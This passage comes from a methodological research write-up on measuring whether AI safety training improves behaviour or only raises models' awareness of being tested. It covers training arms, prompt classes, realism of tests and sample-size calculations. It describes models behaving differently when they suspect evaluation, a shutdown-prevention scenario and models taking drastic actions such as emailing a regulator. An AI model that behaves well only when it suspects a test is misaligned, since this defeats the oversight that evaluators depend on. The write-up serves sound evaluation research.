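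Steering an untrained and a trained model with the same strength might leave them with different levels of awareness, which would complicate such a comparison. Heidari and colleagues found that in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, steering had a larger effect on expressed awareness at later stages of training. In the 32-billion version, the effect was largest in the base model, smaller after fine-tuning and preference training, and larger again at the final stage.

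The laboratory could adjust the steering strength separately for each model until both express the same amount of awareness, but the models might still differ in latent awareness. Strong steering can also damage a model's output. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of strength and layer, and they left those responses out of their averages. If the laboratory dropped empty responses when measuring misbehaviour, and steering produced them on different prompts in the two models, it would again be comparing the models on different sets of episodes.

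## Designing a study that separates the two effects

To measure how safety training changes misbehaviour at a fixed level of awareness, a laboratory could collect 2,200 prompts, half from real usage and half from staged scenarios. It would run every model on each prompt three times: once as written, once with a statement that the situation is real, and once with a statement that it is a test.

### Training arms and seeds

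All the models start from the same checkpoint and differ in what the laboratory trains them on next.

| Arm | Further training | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 0 |
| Full | The safety-training method under study | 3 |
| Control | An equal amount of unrelated data | 3 |
| Awareness-only | Documents about how AI tests work, with no examples of safe behaviour | 3 |

The difference between the full and untrained arms is the total effect of the training, including any effect that further training on other material would also have had. Comparing the full arm with the control removes that part and leaves the effect of the safety content.

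The control is needed because training can change awareness even when the data have nothing to do with tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on sycophantic answers made models more aware of evaluation, as measured by a coding habit they had learned to associate with being evaluated. Suppose awareness is 20% in the untrained model, 28% in the control and 50% after full training. Further training on unrelated data would then account for 8 points of the 30-point increase.

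The awareness-only arm is meant to supply the awareness component of the separable effects approach. If its models recognise a test as often as the fully trained models on every prompt, any difference in misbehaviour between the two groups comes from the safety content. The difference between this arm and the control measures the effect of knowledge of tests alone on behaviour.

This arm may be hard to build. A document that explains how evaluators design tests will usually also explain what they count as failure, so it can teach a model to behave well as well as to recognise tests. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on such documents, and those models scored as safer without mentioning tests. Either kind of learning could explain that result.

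The documents may also teach the model to react to the wrong cues. Donnelly and colleagues trained their model on about 90 million tokens of invented documents. With no system prompt, it added its section sign to 90.8% of its answers on MMLU and to none on HarmBench. If the sign reflects recognition, the model recognized exam questions as tests but not harmful requests, which matter more in a safety test. The laboratory should therefore compare awareness in this arm and the full arm prompt by prompt, and should not rely on this arm if the patterns differ.

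An easier alternative is to repeat the full training without its staged scenarios and compare the result with the full arm, which would show what those scenarios contributed. Training without them might still change the model's awareness of being tested, since this awareness rose in Claude Opus 4.5 even though Anthropic left honeypots out of its training data.

Each trained arm needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the training examples and other random choices. Suppose the misbehaviour rates of models trained by the same method have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Even if the laboratory measures every model perfectly, the 95% interval for the difference between two arms is plus or minus 6.8 points with three runs per arm and 3.9 points with six.

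The laboratory should calculate this interval from one average per training run, because pooling the episodes would make the result look far more certain than it is. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a related problem in studies that treat each model as one unit. With only 11 to 20 models, significance tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

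### Classing prompts before training

Before safety training, the laboratory runs the model ten times on every prompt and counts the runs in which the model recognises a test. It then sorts the prompts into classes by this count, for example zero, one to three, and four or more. Training cannot affect this sorting, so the laboratory can compare the trained and untrained models on all episodes within a class without composition bias.

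Ten runs classify a prompt only roughly. A prompt that the model recognises as a test 20% of the time has an 11% chance of producing no aware runs. Such errors make the classes less distinct but do not bias the comparison, as long as the laboratory measures misbehaviour in fresh runs.

A laboratory that can read the model's token probabilities can classify prompts without generating any reasoning. Aranguri calculated how likely Kimi K2.5 was to begin its reasoning with "This is clearly a test". This score ranked a Fortress prompt above a real user's prompt 83% of the time, compared with 75% for a count of the runs in which the model mentioned a test, even with 100 runs per prompt.

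The classes record where the untrained model was aware, but training may make a model recognise prompts it used to miss. The laboratory should therefore also report the trained models' awareness in each class. Where both rates are low, the total effect is close to the unaware controlled direct effect, and there is no reason to drop episodes. The two effects can differ by at most the sum of the two awareness rates, because keeping a model unaware changes nothing in episodes where it was already unaware. If awareness is 1% before training and 3% after, they differ by at most 4 points. If awareness can only reduce misbehaviour, the total effect overstates the improvement by at most 3 points and understates it by at most 1. All these limits depend on the awareness measure detecting latent awareness.

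The testing software can also filter episodes by awareness without anyone planning it. Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. That model can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. According to Souly and colleagues, it often does so when the tested model refuses or shows signs of suspecting a test. Scoring only the last branch of each conversation would therefore come close to comparing only unaware episodes.

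Souly and colleagues report results separately for the last branch, for any branch and as an average over branches. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) turned branching off so that each conversation had one branch, and the laboratory should do the same.

### Tests built from real usage

Reusing real conversations is the most direct way to get prompts that neither model recognises as tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies to earlier ChatGPT conversations, all three of their measures of awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of traditional test runs, depending on the group of tests.

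Researchers outside an AI laboratory can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private data. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe another method, LURE, by Igor Ivanov and David Africa. It replays the record of a real agent's work and adds a test prompt at the end.

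Agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the results of those actions. When the simulator had only the conversation, a judge shown a simulated continuation and the real one mistook the simulated one for real in 11.6% of pairs. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original run, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

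Real usage contains few serious temptations to misbehave, so the study also needs staged scenarios, which remain easy to recognise as tests. Researchers measure this with the realism win rate, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the test transcript as more realistic than one from real use. To make tests more realistic, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave the model running the test real system prompts, tool definitions and code (*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, 2026). Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise each message in the test and choose the most realistic version.

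| Method | Tested model | Realism win rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompts, tools and code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Criticism of each message | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Criticism of each message | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Criticism of each message | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Criticism of each message | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The models can still tell most of these tests from real use when asked to compare the two, though they may mention being tested far less often. In one variant of the criticism method, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for verbalised awareness fell from 19% to under 1% of the scale, but the model still identified the test in 89% of pairs.

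Part of the gap comes from the scenario itself. When Kissane and colleagues tested a model that could prevent its own shutdown, rewriting the scenario and adding real materials raised the win rate only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports a similar limit for long conversations designed to draw out sycophancy. Individual prompts became harder to distinguish from real ones, but the structure of the conversation and the harmful subject still revealed that it was a test.

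Some real conversations also look like tests. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 1% of their replies to harmful requests from real users. The laboratory should therefore compare awareness on its tests with awareness in real use, not with zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison and finds similar rates for Beam, except on attempts to bypass its safeguards. In those cases, Beam sometimes said that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which its developers think may be useful.

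Making a test more realistic can change which misbehaviour it measures. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the ordinary tests consisted largely of drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, which the more realistic tests did not provoke. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored worse in the realistic tests, often because it went along with harmful requests placed within routine work. The laboratory should therefore report results for real-usage prompts and staged scenarios separately.

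The study should also finalise the prompts before running any of the trained models. If each model criticised its own test, training would change the test as well as the model. GPT-5.5's criticism took account of the test's purpose in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8, so GPT-5.5's tests ended up further from the intended scenario.

### How many prompts the study needs

Suppose the laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misbehaviour from 25% to 20%, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses a standard approximation for this calculation:

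**Episodes per model = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²**

Here p0 and p1 are the two misbehaviour rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen 80% power and 5% significance level. The required sample is 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 independent episodes per model. With 1,100 prompts of each kind, the laboratory could detect an effect of this size separately in real-usage and staged prompts.

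Showing that training affects aware and unaware models differently takes more episodes than the simple comparison, because the estimate is a difference between two differences and combines the chance errors of four rates instead of two. If the rates are between 20% and 25%, detecting a 5-point difference between the effects takes about 2,200 episodes in each of the four cells, which is why the study has 2,200 prompts. The total is four times as many episodes as the simple comparison needs.

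Rare misbehaviour requires much larger samples. To detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, the laboratory would need about 47,000 episodes per model. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for this when estimating how often misbehaviour occurs in deployment.

If neither model misbehaves, the study provides little evidence about what training did. Souly and colleagues had this problem when they tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true misbehavior rate of 0.1% is 77% as likely to get through 520 prompts without misbehaving as a model with a rate of 0.05%, so that result barely helps distinguish the two rates.

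Repeated runs on one prompt add less information than runs on different prompts, because they share whatever makes that prompt tempting or easy to recognise as a test. GYROval gives the usual correction, which divides the number of episodes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same prompt. If ρ is 0.3, 2,000 episodes are equivalent to about 300 independent episodes when they come from 100 prompts with 20 runs each, and to about 1,540 when they come from 1,000 prompts with two runs each.

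Running both models on the same prompts helps because any effect a prompt has on both models equally cancels out when they are compared. But training may help more on some prompts than on others. If its effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of at least 2 points, no matter how many times the laboratory runs each prompt. The study would then detect a true average effect of 5 points at most about 71% of the time.

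*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates each statistic within a prompt first and then across prompts, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. For one of its measurements, counting every answer as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

For most of the study, the laboratory should therefore add more prompts before adding more runs per prompt. To estimate the unaware rate on each prompt, however, it needs repeated runs, so it could choose 200 of the staged prompts at random and run each model 20 times on each one.

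### Reporting and reading the results

The laboratory should choose one main comparison before it sees any results, such as the effect of full training relative to the control on real-usage prompts. A study with several arms, classes of prompt and imposed conditions allows many possible comparisons. If a laboratory made 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and training had no effect, it would have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. evalci can adjust for the number of comparisons.

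The table lists the results to report, with three invented outcomes as examples. Effects are in percentage points, and the bounds assume that training never removes awareness.

| Result | Behaviour improved | Only awareness changed | Results conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-usage prompts, all episodes | −14 | −1 | −10 |
| Awareness on real-usage prompts | 2% to 3% | 2% to 4% | 2% to 3% |
| Staged prompts, all episodes | −16 | −20 | −11 |
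| Awareness on staged prompts | 40% to 50% | 40% to 85% | 40% to 60% |
| Staged prompts, standardised unaware effect | −15 | −10 | −9 |
| Staged prompts, bounds on the never-aware effect | −25 to −5 | −80 to +20 | −30 to +20 |
| Staged prompts, both models told the situation is real | −15 | 0 | −1 |
| Staged prompts, both models told it is a test | −10 | 0 | 0 |

In the "behaviour improved" column, training reduces misbehaviour by a similar amount on real-usage prompts, where awareness hardly changed, and on staged prompts when both models believe the situation is real. The bounds also exclude zero. The laboratory can conclude that training improved the model's behaviour when it does not suspect a test.

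The "only awareness changed" column has the largest improvement on staged prompts, but that improvement disappears when the laboratory imposes the same awareness on both models. The standardised effect is still a 10-point improvement, which could come from causes that vary between runs of the same prompt. On real-usage prompts, the 2-point rise in awareness is enough to explain the 1-point improvement. If the awareness-only arm also misbehaved about 20 points less often on staged prompts, that would support the conclusion that awareness explains the improvement.

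The results conflict if training has a clear effect on real-usage prompts but almost none on staged prompts with an added statement that the situation is real. Training may have worked for everyday temptations but not for the more extreme ones in staged scenarios. Alternatively, the statement may have affected the two models differently. The laboratory can check this because it also ran the real-usage prompts with the statement. If the effect there stays near −10, the statement probably isn't distorting the results and the difference lies in the prompts. If the effect shrinks towards zero, the statement is distorting the results.

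### What to do with a smaller budget

If nine training runs and 66,000 episodes are too expensive for checking one training method, a laboratory can still get most of the information from the cheaper parts of the study. Running the untrained model and one fully trained model on the 2,200 prompts as written takes 4,400 episodes and gives the total effect and both models' awareness rates for each kind of prompt. If awareness is low in both models on the real-usage prompts, these episodes also give a good estimate of the unaware effect on those prompts.

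Adding the two statements brings the total to 13,200 episodes and needs no new training. This helps most when the models differ greatly in awareness on staged prompts. Making the staged prompts more realistic can take much more resources. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared the criticism method with an ordinary test of 235 turns instead of 30, a length they chose so that both methods would use the same resources.

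A laboratory that only wants to know whether this trained model behaves better than the untrained one does not need the control or the extra seeds. A laboratory that plans to recommend the training method, or use it on later models, needs both, and could start with a smaller model to reduce the cost. The awareness-only arm should come last because it takes the most work and may fail to isolate awareness.

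A laboratory that cannot do any of this now can still save the checkpoint from before safety training, the prompts and every transcript, including those in which the model recognised the test. With these, it could add most of the missing comparisons later.
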